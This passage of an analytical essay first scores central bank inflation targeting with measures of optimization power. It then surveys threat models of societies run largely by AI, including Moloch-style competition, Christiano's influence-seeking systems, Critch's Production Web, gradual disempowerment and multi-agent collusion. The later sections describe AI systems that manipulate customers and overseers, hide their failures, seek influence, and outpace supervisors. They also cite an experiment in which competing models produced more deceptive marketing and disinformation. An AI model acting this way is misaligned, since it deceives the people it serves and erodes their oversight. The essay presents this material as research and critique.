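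Treating the years as independent is a simplification that raises the score considerably. High inflation in one year makes it more likely in the next, because workers ask for higher wages and firms pass on the cost. If the years came in pairs that were either both good or both bad, 8 good years out of 10 would become 4 good pairs out of 5. With a 25% chance for each pair, the probability of getting at least that many is 1/64, so the score falls from 11.2 bits to 6. If all ten years had to be good or bad together, it would be 2 bits.

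### What would have happened without a target?

Economists have argued for years about the right baseline for judging inflation targeting, though they don't measure its effect in bits. Britain adopted an inflation target in October 1992, and in 2002 Mervyn King, soon to become governor of the Bank of England, said that inflation had since been lower and more stable. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004), Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan examined whether targets had contributed to such improvements. They compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s, including Britain, with thirteen that didn't.

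In the seven targeting countries, inflation averaged 5.84% between 1985 and the introduction of targets, then fell to an average of 1.88%, a drop of 3.96 percentage points. In the other thirteen, it fell from 3.72% to 1.95% at around the same time, a drop of 1.77 points. The drop was about 2.2 points larger in the countries with targets, which looks like a large benefit.

Ball and Sheridan argued that most of this was regression to the mean. They compared it to a baseball coach who tells hitters to sleep next to their bats. Only the players with terrible averages are desperate enough to try it, and they will probably improve anyway, because a terrible season is partly bad luck. Countries with high inflation likewise had more reason to adopt a target, and their inflation was likely to fall further whatever they did. When Ball and Sheridan took each country's initial inflation into account,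 they got this equation:

$\text{change in inflation} = 1.12 - 0.55\,T - 0.78 \times \text{initial inflation}$

Here $T$ is 1 for a country with a target and 0 for one without. The estimated effect of a target shrinks to 0.55 points, and with a p-value of 0.14, it could easily be due to chance.

British inflation averaged 5.50% before the target and 2.43% afterwards. For a country that started at 5.50% and had no target, the equation predicts a fall to 2.33%, almost the same as Britain's actual average. If lower inflation counts as better, a result in the middle of what the baseline predicts amounts to about 1 bit of optimization.

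Ball and Sheridan also found no clear benefit for the stability of inflation, economic growth or interest rates. They didn't conclude that targets were harmful, and suggested that targets might help if something like the 1970s oil shocks happened again.

The economist Mark Gertler, who commented on the paper at the conference, agreed that the earlier evidence was unreliable but didn't think the new evidence showed that targets were useless. Suppose high inflation leads countries to adopt targets, and the targets then bring inflation down. An equation that includes initial inflation will attribute the targets' effect to initial inflation. Gertler also thought that many of the thirteen countries had behaved as if they had targets. Norway, for instance, had no official target but kept its currency stable against Sweden's, and Sweden had one. Ball replied that he and Sheridan had tried many ways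 of classifying the countries without finding a significant effect.

The dispute continued. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel's *Does Inflation Targeting Make a Difference?* (2007) found that inflation targets help countries achieve lower inflation in the long run and reduce the effect of oil-price shocks. In a later paper, *The Performance of Alternative Monetary Regimes*, Ball still found little evidence of an effect in advanced economies, but some evidence of benefits in emerging ones.

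All of these studies compare central banks that have targets with central banks that don't. They provide little evidence about what would happen without a central bank, so central banks could be very powerful even if targeting has only a small effect. To score the Bank of England itself, we would have to decide what would replace it. Britain might have used the euro, or politicians might have set interest rates, as they did until 1997, and each alternative gives a different baseline. We also can't remove the Bank and assume everything else stays the same, because firms and unions set prices and wages partly according to what they expect the Bank to do.

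Countries for comparison have also become harder to find. The United States and Japan, two of the thirteen without targets, have since adopted a goal of 2%. If targets work and every rich country has one, we can no longer see the benefit by comparing rich countries.

### Who deserves the credit?

Even with a good baseline, we would still have to decide how much of the result is due to the Bank, how much to the government and how much to the rest of the world. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), from November, attributes the current rise in inflation mostly to global energy prices, which have risen during a conflict in the Middle East. Igwe (2026), in *A rate rise is the right decision, but stop blaming Iran*, argues that the government should deal with the underlying causes of high costs instead of blaming events abroad.

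There is some evidence for both views. Core inflation, which leaves out energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, was 2.8% in October, inside the band. But Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026) also cites a business survey in which 69% of firms said rising labour costs were forcing them to raise prices.

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't divide the credit even if we know all the probabilities. Suppose that a good record would have had a 1 in 4 chance without the Bank, a 1 in 4 chance without a careful government, and a 1 in 64 chance without either. The Bank then scores 2 bits, the government scores 2 bits, and the two together score 6. The remaining 2 bits don't belong to either alone, because each can partly make up for the absence of the other. If each had instead been useless without the other, removing either one would have been as bad as removing both. Each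 would then have scored 6 bits, and adding their scores would count the same 6 bits twice.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* avoids this problem by treating the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as a single system. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person couldn't earn anything without it. Flint thinks this question has no answer, just as we can't say whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. We can say only that the person and the surrounding economy, taken together, tend to move towards a higher bank balance.

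In this account, we look at the whole British economy, including the Bank, and ask whether inflation returns to about 2% after a disturbance. Flint's example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If somebody knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it and still finish the house. British inflation also recovered from a large disturbance, reaching 11.1% in October 2022 and returning to 2.0% by May 2024. We can see this recovery without estimating the odds of a world without the Bank.

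However, some of that recovery would have happened automatically. Inflation is the change in prices over twelve months. If an energy shock raises all prices by 5% in one month, and they otherwise rise by 2% a year, inflation will be about 7% for a year and then drop back to 2%, even if the central bank does nothing. In that case, the economy resembles another of Flint's examples, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Flint compares this with a valley that also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the ball, the robot can lift the ball over it, but gravity alone can't.

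On this view, the Bank's contribution is the range of additional shocks from which inflation recovers because the Bank is there. The Bank probably matters most when higher energy prices start a cycle in which wages and prices push each other up. Looking at shocks seems better than counting good years, since the Bank's contribution is visible only when something goes wrong. But to find out which shocks the economy would have survived anyway, we still have to imagine it without the Bank. Flint's definition can identify an optimizing system without this baseline, but we need it to say how much a particular part contributes.

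Flint also considers how easily a system can be retargeted. A tree is hard to retarget, because one would have to alter the genes in all its cells. An economy with a central bank looks much easier, since the chancellor can change the official inflation target with a letter. If inflation reliably followed the number in the letter, that would be good evidence that the Bank was steering it.

### What is the Bank really aiming for?

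The measure also needs a preference ordering, and the one implied by the official target may not best predict what the Bank does. In November 2026 the Bank raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to 4%, although it expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. Its stated aim is to return inflation to 2% "in the medium term". Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so even a bank that cared only about inflation might accept a temporary rise that it was too late to prevent. The decision therefore does not by itself show that the Bank also cares about jobs and growth.

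Some shocks provide more evidence about this than others. If people suddenly spend more, inflation and employment both go up, and a bank will raise its rate whether it cares about inflation alone or about both. If energy becomes more expensive, prices go up while the economy weakens, and a bank that also cares about jobs will usually raise its rate less than one that cares only about inflation. When economists discussed Ball and Sheridan's paper, Stephen Cecchetti suggested that countries with and without targets might have chosen different compromises between stable prices and stable output, in which case comparing their inflation wouldn't show which of them had the better policy.

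The phrase "in the medium term" also makes the official target hard to test, because 5% inflation next year doesn't contradict it. For the target to pass Yudkowsky's test of predictive benefit, we would have to name a deadline in advance, such as two years after energy prices stop rising.

A score based on inflation covers only part of what the Bank does, because the Bank has other official goals. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) gives another of the Bank's committees the primary objective of keeping the financial system stable and a secondary one of supporting the government's economic policy.

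Even the inflation target depends on how the index weights different households' spending. *Inflation composition and monetary stabilization* (2026), a staff paper from the Bank, examines when a cost-of-living index is also the right guide for policy. The CPI weights each product by its share of all household spending, so people who spend more count for more, much as they do in a market's wealth-weighted ordering. Suppose energy prices rise by 20% and other prices by 1.5%. If energy is 6% of total spending, inflation is 2.6%, which is inside the band. For a poorer household that spends 12% of its budget on energy, inflation is 3.7%, so the Bank could meet its target while that household's costs rose too fast.

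### Later attempts to improve the measure

Counting good years treats inflation of 3.1% and 11.1% as equally bad. We could rank years by their distance from 2%, but we would still have to combine ten years into one result. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that if we have only a ranking of the states a system can be in, we can summarize a period only by picking one position in the ranking, such as the middle or the worst. We would still have to choose which position to use. From 2016 to 2025, inflation was about one percentage point from the target in a middling year, but seven points from it in the worst.

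Two posts from 2023 looked for a better measure. The first, mattmacdermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, defines the baseline as a "default distribution", our beliefs about what happens if we don't act or if we take some default action. This clarifies the definition but doesn't supply the probabilities, and one commenter thought finding the right distribution was "the entire problem, basically".

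*Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) includes an example in which Yudkowsky's measure favours the worse option. To put the example in terms of inflation, suppose that 2%, 3% and 10% are equally likely by default, and that we value them at 4, 3 and 0. One bank always delivers 3%. Another delivers 2% half the time and 10% the other half. The first bank's results are worth 3, and the second's are worth 2 on average. But the first bank scores 0.58 bits and the second averages 0.79, because the best outcome scores much higher than the second best, and the measure doesn't account for how bad the worst one is.

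Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then listed six properties that a good measure should have. For instance, it should be zero when an action doesn't change expected utility, and it should rise whenever expected utility does. They proved that any measure with all six properties is just expected utility on a different scale. If we care only about whether a year is good, using such a measure is equivalent to saying that the bank raised the chance of a good year from, say, 25% to 80%.

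They also presented a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up one of the six properties. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the default probabilities, whether or not the change is good. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an equally good result on average, so pointless changes earn nothing. For a single year, if the chance of good inflation is $q$ by default and a higher figure, $r$, with the bank, the disturbance is:

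$q \log_2 \dfrac{q}{r} + (1-q) \log_2 \dfrac{1-q}{1-r}$

The next table compares this with the average score from Yudkowsky's measure, for a bank that achieves good inflation in 80% of years.

| Chance of a good year without the bank | Yudkowsky's measure, bits per year | Garrabrant's proposal, bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0 |

In the last row the bank makes no difference. Garrabrant's proposal correctly gives it a score of zero, while Yudkowsky's measure gives it some credit for good years that would have happened anyway. Under both, raising the baseline from 25% to 60% greatly reduces the score, and neither measure determines which baseline is right. For a central bank, it may be more useful to report the estimated effect in ordinary units with its margin of error, as Ball and Sheridan did. A claim that targets lower inflation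 by half a percentage point is easier to check than a claim that they are worth a certain number of bits.

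## Societies run largely by AI: risk models without a single agent

The formula for optimization power is of little use for a whole society. Unlike a central bank, a society has no official target and no committee trying to hit one, and nobody can estimate what would happen without that society. One can still ask which outcomes a society's institutions tend to produce, and whether people would like those outcomes if AI did most of the work. Since 2014, several writers have built threat models around these questions. Most of these models don't involve a machine seizing power, and some don't involve a machine trying to.

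### Competition that everybody hates

Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, named a common kind of trap after an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. When people compete for profit, one of them may find a way to earn more by giving up something else they all value. The others then have to do the same or lose. Once everyone has done it, nobody is ahead and they have all lost what they gave up.

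One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn \$1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm \$1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs \$300 a month. If every farmer runs one, they each earn \$700. But a farmer who then switches the filter off earns \$999, while the others earn \$699. Switching off gains a farmer \$299 whatever the others do, so the farmers switch off their filters one by one until they all earn nothing again. They all prefer \$700 to nothing, yet they end up with an outcome near the bottom of their shared ranking.

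*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. That wouldn't be enough on this lake. A farmer who counts a dollar someone else loses as 5 cents of their own would weigh about \$50 of harm against a gain of \$299. They would need to count it as at least 30 cents for niceness to win. Real farmers, however, can also sign an agreement and fine anyone who breaks it.

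Alexander thought four things had kept competition from destroying everything else people value. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that people can use some for things that don't help them compete. Competition also has physical limits, since even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. Firms often compete to give customers what they want. And people can coordinate, for instance through governments. He didn't expect the first three to survive sufficiently advanced technology. The physical limits protect people only while competitors need human bodies and brains.

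### An economy without customers

Alexander took this further in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots to increase profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, there would be new mines, factories and perhaps spaceships, but nobody would benefit from them.

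In the simplest case, one company makes mining robots from steel and another uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever, whether or not anyone else wanted either product.

Alexander then argued against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies had to sell to people or to earlier companies, so every supply chain should lead back to human demand. Somebody would have to finance a group of companies that sold only to each other, and nobody has a reason to. He thought ownership should lead back to people in the same way.

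He was less sure about very long chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any consumer, and each layer does something slightly different from what the next one needs, the mine may end up doing something very different from what the consumer needs. For instance, if each layer preserves 99% of the value to the next and the losses compound, 37% is left after a hundred layers, or less than 1% if each layer preserves 95%. This assumes that the errors never cancel out and that customers don't respond by buying elsewhere, though they usually do.

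A commenter named Graeme doubted that anyone could replace consumers, since there were seven billion of them. Even if AI made nearly everybody obsolete, he wrote, a few million extremely rich owners would remain. That is a good argument against an economy with no human customers at all, but it still allows the other 99.9% of people to become obsolete.

Alexander was working out what would follow from Hanson's assumptions of fast growth without a sudden leap, but he didn't expect this future. Much like the Institute, he expected superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab" before anybody could build an economy around it.

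### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which people stay nominally in charge of their institutions. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can quickly test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue quickly measurable goals, which institutions already favour.

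For a while, pursuing the measurable goal also advances the real one. A police force with fewer complaints has probably prevented some crimes. But it can also reduce complaints by hiding its failures or intimidating the people who complain, and a more powerful search is more likely to find such methods. Companies that aim for profit would increasingly manipulate their customers. Investors who tried to do good with their profits would be surrounded by advisers who manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

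People would respond with better measures and new rules. As the system became more complicated, they would need AI for this too, and would have to judge that AI by something measurable. Christiano doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

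As with the water pumps, a process can score highly on one ranking and badly on another. In Christiano's scenario, the gap also grows over time, because stronger optimization raises the measured score but delivers less of what people wanted.

The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence. They could do well in training because good results earn them more influence, then act against people later. He says this concern applies whether the reasoning takes place in one computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". But these systems have aims of their own, so this part of his account is closer to the Institute's.

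### The same result, whoever acts

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wanted to describe catastrophes that have no single culprit. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he defines a RAAP by two features. It tends to continue if somebody interferes with it, and it doesn't much matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, that person catches up. The people at the front may change places with those at the back, and the group still arrives. If you want to keep one friend away, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

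Critch's main story is about what he calls the Production Web:

1. Software companies sell AI tools that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't use them fall behind.
2. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another, because they make decisions faster. Together they come to need nothing from outside.
3. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to show a court that anybody has suffered harm.
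4. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing, and people come to depend on them for basic needs.
5. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more firms, so the others relax their rules to keep up. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to pressure to produce. This pressure acts as a control loop that favours faster producers over slower ones, including humans.

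This fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system fairly well, because many starting points lead to a few end states despite disturbances. Critch preferred not to call such processes agents because he thought the term would cause confusion. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments under the name tkgilbert, said that in these cases one should look at roles and market structure. The presence of monopolies, unions or captured regulators may explain more than the actions of any particular firm.

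Critch also describes two countries that each threaten to destroy the other in response to an attack. In one version, computers launch the weapons after a false alarm. In the other, officers receive the same false alarm and follow their instructions. Everybody dies in both versions because the danger comes from the mutual threats, whether computers or people carry them out.

Critch's stories make the concept clear, but he chose their endings, so they can't show that real competition is as hard to stop. Governments did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies made money from them. Critch accepts that some of these processes are good, and he would like private regulators to compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

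### Why institutions serve people at all

Most of these stories start with institutions that serve people reasonably well and describe how they stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, examines why institutions serve people in the first place. Part of the explanation is that people deliberately control them by voting, choosing what to buy, and protesting. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to treat people well even when nobody forces them to. AI could remove that reason by making institutions less dependent on people.

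Firms need workers, so they have to pay them. Workers spend their wages on what they want, and other firms produce goods to meet that demand. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages go to fewer people, and most spending comes from whoever owns the AI or from automated firms buying from one another. People may also leave investment decisions to AI because it decides better and faster.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that relies on taxes has reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that relies on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, which can often ignore its citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But it still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve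 in its army.

**Culture.** Stories, beliefs and customs have so far needed human minds to spread, so customs that quickly killed everyone who adopted them could not spread far. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture's content, ideas can spread among them without being good for any human. AI could also be better than people at making arguments and providing company, so people might spend less time influencing one another.

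Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. People normally use one system to correct another, as when voters ask a government to restrain companies. This works less well if the government gets most of its revenue from those companies and AI produces most of what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent, and that it could plausibly lead to extinction because people need a lot of resources to live well. They write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

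An institution's preference ordering over outcomes for people depends on what it needs from them, so the ordering can change when the institution's inputs do, even if its goal stays the same. For example, a government that cares only about revenue might consider spending \$10 billion on schools. If the schools raise their pupils' lifetime wages by \$50 billion and tax takes 30%, the government gets \$15 billion back, so it builds them and ranks educated citizens above uneducated ones. If competition from AI cuts the wage gain to \$20 billion, the government gets only \$6 billion back. It then spends the money on something else and no longer ranks educated citizens higher, although its goal is still revenue.

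A market changes its ranking more directly, because it weights people by what they spend. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60. AI raises output to 1,000, and workers receive 100. They are now two-thirds richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, and so has their influence over what the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and people can live comfortably under it. It becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs. That could happen if demand from data centres raised the price of land, energy and water until 100 units bought less food and housing than 60 used to.

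*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to government. Institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will try to do without it. Citizens would keep their votes and officials their formal authority, but neither would much affect what happened.

### Groups of AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to interactions among many AI agents. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that most safety methods assume one powerful system. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. For example, one agent might search for a company's filings, a second extract the figures, a third run the calculations, and a fourth assign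 the work and write the report, though none of them could analyse the company alone.

Such a system might emerge unnoticed, since developers test agents one at a time. A better method of dividing up tasks could also suddenly make the whole group much more capable. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters in the network that become permanent and exchange unusually large amounts of information.

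Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR, a group that tests AI systems, has since estimated a limit well above three hours for the best public models. This weakens one of the paper's premises, because the more a single model can do, the less anybody needs a patchwork of agents to reach general intelligence. But very capable agents will also trade, compete and collude, and Tomašev and colleagues intend their safeguards for those agents too.

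Their paper contains no experiments, but others have tested parts of the problem. Tomašev and colleagues cite economists who found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market, without communicating. The Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* discusses an experiment by Batu El and James Zou, from October 2025, which borrowed its title from Alexander's essay. They trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, with these results:

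| Setting | Gain for the model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models behaved this way even when they were instructed to be truthful. Their training favoured whatever the audience preferred. The audiences were simulated, and a rise of 188.6% can start from a low level, so the figures are weak evidence of how much disinformation real competition would produce. But they support the mechanism that Alexander and Christiano described. So do Shen and colleagues' AI consultancies, in which agents made more profitable and less ethical plans together than alone.

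### Would people notice and stop it?

The most common objection is that people would have AI advisers too. Honest, competent advisers would warn people that they were losing influence, and people could vote for something else. If only some organizations behaved badly, others could take them to court. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of why people couldn't deal with these problems as they appeared, and offers a guess that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

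One reply is that a warning doesn't solve the problem. Climate scientists have published clear warnings for decades, and governments have still done too little. An adviser might tell people they need to reform their government, yet refuse to help them put pressure on it because the adviser's safety rules forbid political interference. Advice is also most useful to people who already have power. These are reasons advice may fail, but unlike climate reports, good advisers could help people negotiate and organize much better than they do now.

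People may also come to rely on the adviser too much. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures this for one person with the formula:

$\text{disempowerment} = V_{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{now}}]$

The first term is what the person could have achieved at the start with no adviser. The second is what they can expect to achieve if they carry on as they are now. Both use the person's original preferences. If the values are 10 and 7, the person has lost 3. With a good adviser, the loss can be negative, meaning a gain. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less by ignoring it, even if their goals never change. The model leaves out advisers that change what people want, which may be the more serious problem.

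*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so training an AI on user ratings could make the problem worse. The study also connects these cases to the prospect of societies run largely by AI. If teams of people and AI express values that the people wouldn't have expressed alone, and still outcompete purely human teams, more and more important work will reflect those values.

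Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. The people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals who know how to organize. He also expects results to vary by place, because the European Union's stronger social protections may help it absorb job losses better than the United States.

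Jedlička is probably right that a quiet slide into powerlessness is unlikely everywhere. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the theory is that this need will decline. Employers also adopted the looms despite the protests. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while institutions still depend on people, and least likely once the harm is obvious to everybody.

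### Does competition have to hurt people?

Critics of Critch's story questioned whether it makes sense if each company's AI is aligned with its shareholders. A company with such an AI would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would do so for the shareholders, so it is unclear why it would destroy the air they breathe.

In the fish farm example, each farm serves its owner faithfully, yet all the owners end up with nothing because most of the damage from each farm falls on others. This argument is weakened by the fact that well-aligned AI systems should be unusually good at negotiating agreements to keep the pollution filters on. Owners with shares in every farm would also want the filters on, since all the damage would fall on them. Shared ownership could therefore reduce the danger, for instance if everybody owned a fund that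 invests in the whole economy. But it might be hard to build a fund that keeps up with such a fast-changing economy, and people who own nothing would still depend on taxes or charity.

Competition could also favour people who want nothing except growth. Suppose two equally rich groups earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends some of its earnings on its members' lives and grows 8% a year. After a century, the first group is about six times as rich as the second. But the second is about 2,200 times richer than when it started, so falling behind doesn't seem disastrous in itself. The gap matters if the two groups bid against each other for things in fixed supply, such as land, or if the richer group is willing to take the rest by force.

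*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better. It could even increase people's real control over their circumstances, as a good doctor does for a patient. This argument is reasonable for a single decision that people can reverse, but less reassuring if they can't.

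### Is there a misaligned AI in the story after all?

A sceptic could accept that these disasters are possible but attribute them to misaligned agents, and for two of the models that looks correct. Christiano presents both of his scenarios as results of failing at intent alignment, the task of building AI that tries to do what its users want. In the Production Web, the companies' "true objectives" are opaque results of training that nobody chose, so the machines that run them are misaligned in the ordinary sense. The story would test Critch's idea better if every company did exactly what its owners wanted.

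Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligned AI isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, but this depends largely on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer or user wants, a government that cares mainly about revenue can still neglect its schools, even if its AI is perfectly obedient. If it means that the AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, then a powerful enough aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment almost by definition. AI companies mostly work on something closer to the first kind of alignment, so the paper's claim is a fair criticism of what they are doing, but it doesn't prove that the second kind would fail.

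### Different models, different remedies

The models disagree most usefully about what to do.

| Model | What steers the outcome | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute's single AI | One agent's goal | Choose a safe goal before switching it on |
| Alexander | Competition | A benevolent power strong enough to end it |
| Christiano | Measurable targets | AI that tries to do what its users intend |
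| Critch | Pressure to produce | Aligned AI, plus less competitive ways of interacting |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Track and limit AI's influence, and strengthen people's |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Interactions among agents | Market rules, safe agents, monitoring and law |

In the Institute's model, designers have one chance to get the AI's goal right, and if they succeed, the AI handles the rest. Alexander's remedy for a problem with many competitors has the same form. He hopes for what he calls a Gardener, a single entity that optimizes for human values and is too strong for anyone to compete with. The Gardener would stop the fish farmers from polluting the lake, but if its values were slightly wrong, nobody could correct it.

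Remedies for institutions don't all have to be right at once, but people have to maintain them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy, culture and government still depends on people. Governments could require human decisions in important matters, or tax AI and share the revenue. Citizens could use AI to represent their interests and make democracy faster. The paper also calls for research on aligning whole systems of institutions, which hardly exists as a field. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic, and its writer knows of no good solution. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work has to come after AI systems are built, in managing how society adopts them and ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.

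Tomašev and colleagues have the most detailed plan, in which agents would trade inside controlled markets with limited access to the outside world. An agent would leave a deposit before taking on a risky task and lose it if it behaved badly. Automatic circuit breakers would slow trading if activity suddenly jumped. Agents would also pay for harm to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that was 95% redundant, but little for adding something new. They argue that such a market may be easier to govern than a single superintelligence, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than thoughts.

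The plan faces the same pressures as the lake. Safety checks take time and money, so unsafe agents can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents. Isolating the market is also difficult. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that a market with no connection to the real economy would be useless, but any connection could let a crisis through. Somebody has to run the central registry and the circuit breakers, and a company, a government or the agents themselves might take control of them.

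Critch's story about banks points to another difficulty. A country with strict rules may lose its AI companies to a country without them. Taxing AI would have the same problem. Governments have faced this before with ordinary companies, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In 2025, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of it.

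## Comparing the cases: why the analysis settled on one agent

The table compares the seven candidate optimizers on six properties that affect how dangerous each could be. Nobody has yet built a self-improving AI or a society run largely by AI, so those two rows contain assumptions instead of observations.

| Case | Stable preference ordering | Power | Speed | Can rewrite its own workings | Internal coordination | Outside checks |
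|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Only within one population at one time | Immense over millions of years | Very slow | Hardly | None | Few |
| Self-improving AI | Yes, by assumption | Possibly decisive | Far faster than people | Yes, by assumption | Nearly perfect | None, once far enough ahead |
| World economy | No agreed one; money values as a proxy | Very high | Doubles in about 23 years | Its technology and rules, but not human brains | Loose | Almost none from outside |
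| Markets | Yes at any moment, but shifts with wealth | High where people can pay | Prices fast, production slower | Mostly no | Prices and contracts | Law, taxes, public provision |
| Corporations | Roughly profit | Superhuman on tasks that divide well | That of their staff | Rules and staff, but not brains | Partial | Rivals, courts, customers |
| Central bank | Official target, with unstated compromises | Disputed | A year or more | Little; the law sets its job | Good | Government and parliament |
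| Society run largely by AI | Shifts as institutions need people less | Very high | Possibly far faster than today | Yes, if AI designs its successors | Varies | Weaken as people lose influence |

All seven can favour outcomes that differ from what people need without intending to harm anyone. A stable preference ordering is a poor guide to danger. The central bank has the clearest ordering of the real cases, and nobody expects it to wipe out humanity, while natural selection has a very limited ordering and can still drive a species extinct.

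The self-improving AI stands out mainly for its speed, its ability to rewrite itself and its freedom from outside checks. Its speed also weakens those checks, because rivals and regulators can't keep up. Yudkowsky's risk chapter describes an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and so would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. A board of directors that met every three months to supervise it would leave it a quarter of a million years to think between meetings.

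Some of the contrast arises because the AI was imaginary. The Institute's writers could give it a fixed goal and perfect coordination, whereas real institutions such as corporations have lazy executives and incompatible databases.

The corporation is also easy to contrast with the AI, because so many outside institutions restrain it. The world economy is harder to contrast, because governments restrain parts of it but none controls the whole, and they all depend on it for revenue. A society run largely by AI would be harder still, since it might match the imagined AI in speed and self-improvement while people became less able to correct it.

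### The order of events

The dates help separate the Institute's original reasons for concentrating on one AI from the reasons it gave later. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky's main publications between 1998 and 2002 were about designing a superhuman AI, and a related project began work on a programming language, Flare, to help build it. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky spent about 280 pages on how to make such an AI benevolent.

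The general concept of optimization came afterwards. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realized, thanks to his "insight into optimization", what it would have done. So one of the first things he applied the concept to was his own AI design.

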